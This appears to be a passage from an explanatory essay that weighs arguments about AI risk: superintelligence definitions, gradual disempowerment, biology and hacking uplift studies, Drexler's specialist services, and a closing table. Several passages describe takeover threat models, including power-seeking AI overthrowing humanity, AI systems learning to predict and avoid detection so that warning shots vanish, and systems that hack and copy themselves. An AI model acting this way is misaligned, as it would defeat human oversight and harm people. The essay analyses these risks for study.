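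The supplement argues that we can score predictions objectively by taking the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Under this rule, forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they believe. But this doesn't put all forecasters on one scale. Suppose one forecaster typically gives the truth a probability of 80% on questions about weather and 50% on questions about elections, while another does the reverse. Which one scores higher depends on whether the test has more questions about weather or elections. Steering is harder to score because we also have to know what the agent wanted. For example, getting a pineapple pizza is a success only if the agent likes pineapple.

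The book defines a superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering problem. Like Bostrom's definition, this one describes near-dominance. Arbital, a reference site Yudkowsky contributed to, describes a superintelligence as superhuman in every cognitive domain, but not all-knowing or all-powerful.

The argument requires only that an AI be better than us at the things that would decide a conflict. An AI that was worse than us at judging wine or comforting a child could still win if it was better at predicting our moves, getting around our defenses and developing technology. Even then, it might not win. A review in Lawfare says the book leaves three questions open, including whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

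Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that the definition assumes the conclusion. If intelligence includes steering, any sufficiently intelligent system is by definition an agent that shapes the world, whereas Google Maps can predict how long a commute will take without being able to drive the car. The supplement's answer is that very good prediction requires some steering. For example, physicists have to plan experiments, and may have to change the plan halfway through if they find they need stronger magnets. But an AI that plans experiments well isn't necessarily good at winning conflicts. That depends on whether one skill transfers to the other, and the training experiments on small models gave mixed results on transfer between skills.

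### Losing influence one job at a time

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe without a takeover. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without human work. About 60% of the United States' gross domestic product pays for labor. Governments need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate people and listen to them. A government that lived mostly on taxes from AI companies would have much less reason to do so. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, but it could last longer if AI systems spread it.

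This argument requires only that AI become the more competitive choice in one role after another. A different system can fill each role, and none of them has to seek power or do the work better than people. Suppose a translator charges $50 for a document, while an AI translation costs $1 plus $10 to fix its mistakes. A company will probably choose the AI. This comparison combines quality and cost into one number, but the weights depend on what the employer is willing to pay, and the number applies only to that job.

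The argument does require AI to outcompete people in many roles. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen in almost all of society's functions. They also present a simplified model in which wages first rise as machines take over some tasks, then collapse before machines can do all of them. Wages probably rise at first because the work only people can do becomes the bottleneck. People who do essential work that machines can't would also keep some bargaining power. If only human technicians could repair power lines, they could threaten to let the data centers lose power, though this would help the technicians more than everyone else.

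*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This is a fair challenge to the most extreme outcomes, because a society with collapsing institutions might not be able to keep building data centers. The challenge is weaker against what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but gradually stop having much say in what happens, because the economy could grow quickly throughout.

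### One dangerous skill

Arguments about misuse require the least from AI. A person who wants to cause harm already has the goal, so the AI only has to supply a skill that the person lacks. It doesn't have to outperform experts, because the danger is that many more people could do what only experts can do now. The relevant comparison is between what a person can do with the AI and without it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, about half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading language models with some safeguards turned off. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. All three were completed by 4 of the 77 people with language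 models (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%).

The models may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with language models had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced AI.

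Models from the same period helped much more with biology problems done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The study had only 57 participants, but the 95% interval for the accuracy ratio, 2.6 to 6.9, is well above 1, which would mean no effect.

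The two studies' results probably differ because laboratory work also takes practical skill, such as handling cells without contaminating them. In Hong and colleagues' trial, both groups said that YouTube had helped them more than any language model. So even someone making an argument about one dangerous skill has to identify which skill people lack. Both studies used models more than a year older than those of late 2026, and automated laboratories could reduce the need for practical skill.

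Hackers don't face this physical obstacle, since they can do nearly all their work on a computer. But defenders can use the same skill. OpenAI's systems, for example, drafted patches for the flaws they had found in the Linux kernel. Carlsmith points out that an attack has to be judged against the defenses of its time.

### Many specialists

In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI might arrive as a large collection of services instead of one agent. Each service would do a limited task, such as translating a text or designing a chip, and some would develop new services. Together they could do what people expect of a superintelligence, although none would need broad abilities or long-term goals.

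A group of narrow systems can outperform a person at every task even if no single system can. Suppose a person scores 6 out of 10 at research, persuasion and hacking, while three AI systems score (9, 2, 2), (2, 9, 2) and (2, 2, 9). The person beats each system at two of the three tasks, but if each task goes to the system that is best at it, the group scores 9 at all three. Coordinating the systems is difficult, though. If a project requires ten handoffs between systems and each independently goes well 90% of the time, all ten go well only about 35% of the time.

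If people coordinate the specialized systems, they can refuse to pass on a dangerous request. But Carlsmith expects competition to push companies to automate more of this work, and he warns that a well-coordinated set of specialized systems could act like one general agent. Some specialized systems would be dangerous by themselves, such as one that was very good at breaking into computers and copying itself.

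Drexler's proposal is mainly a reason to worry less about an AI that seeks power. It is less reassuring about misuse, since a criminal needs only one of the services, or about gradual disempowerment, since a collection of cheap services is what would replace people in one job after another.

### Whether uneven ability makes AI safer

A lasting weakness could give people some control over an AI. For example, a system that does brilliant science but can't maintain its own hardware depends on people to repair it. Developers could also leave some abilities out on purpose. Carlsmith suggests that an AI skilled at a particular kind of research, but not at hacking, persuasion or military strategy, would be much less dangerous and about as useful for curing cancer.

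But developers make money by removing weaknesses, so this kind of limit may not last. An AI might also get around a weakness by paying people to do what it can't.

Uneven ability can make danger harder to see, too. An AI can excel at one task and fail at another that looks easier, so its failure at a children's puzzle is poor evidence that it can't break into a bank's computers. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also agree with Schneider that AI doesn't have to pass through a humanlike stage on the way to superintelligence. If governments wait to act until a machine can do everything a person can, the dangerous abilities may appear first.

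The order in which AI systems gain abilities also matters. If they learn to steal money before they learn to judge whether they will get caught, people will catch some of them and have time to respond. Carlsmith calls these failures warning shots. He expects fewer of them as AI systems get better at predicting what people will detect, whether or not the systems become safer. If they gain that skill early, there may be almost no warning. Even early warnings aren't always enough. Greenhouse gases are still a problem, although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

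Uneven ability seems to offer real but temporary protection against a takeover. It offers much less against misuse, because the person using the AI can make up for many of its weaknesses.

### What each argument needs

Of the arguments in this section and the previous one, only Bostrom's original speed equation and Yudkowsky's line of intelligence extending past Einstein require a single quantity for intelligence as a whole.

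| Argument | Comparison it needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | A cardinal measure of skill at AI research, and a link from that skill to other powers | In 2026 tests, AI was strong at engineering but weak at original research |
| Bostrom's speed equation | One cardinal quantity that grows over time | No such measure of general intelligence, though research output could replace it |
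| Speed explosion | Computing speed | Chips have sped up for decades, but factories and physical limits could slow the loop |
| Line past Einstein | One cardinal scale for people and all other minds | No such scale; machines took decades to cross the human range in chess |
| Extending an index or time horizon | A cardinal measure of performance on specified tasks | Time horizons have grown exponentially, but can't measure tasks beyond human ability |
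| Gorilla analogy | Near-dominance of humans over gorillas, and of machines over humans | The first holds, but much of human power comes from culture |
| Orthogonality thesis | None | Mostly philosophical; developers can train narrow systems toward many goals |
| Power-seeking (Carlsmith) | Better than the best humans at some tasks that bring power, then stronger than organized humanity | AI leads at some tasks, but nobody knows how a contest with humanity would go |
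| Takeover with a few strategic abilities | Better than the rest of civilization at those abilities, with no weakness that blocks the plan | Mostly reasoning about scenarios |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Dominance in the domains that decide a conflict | Mostly reasoning about scenarios |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Cheaper or better than people, role by role, in enough roles | None of six models met an employer's standard in a November 2026 test |
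| Misuse | What a person can do with AI and without it, for one harmful skill | With mid-2025 models, no significant gain in the laboratory but large gains on computer tasks |
| Many specialists | Dominance by a group of systems, not by any one of them | Specialized systems excel at chess and protein structure; coordination on a large scale is uncertain |
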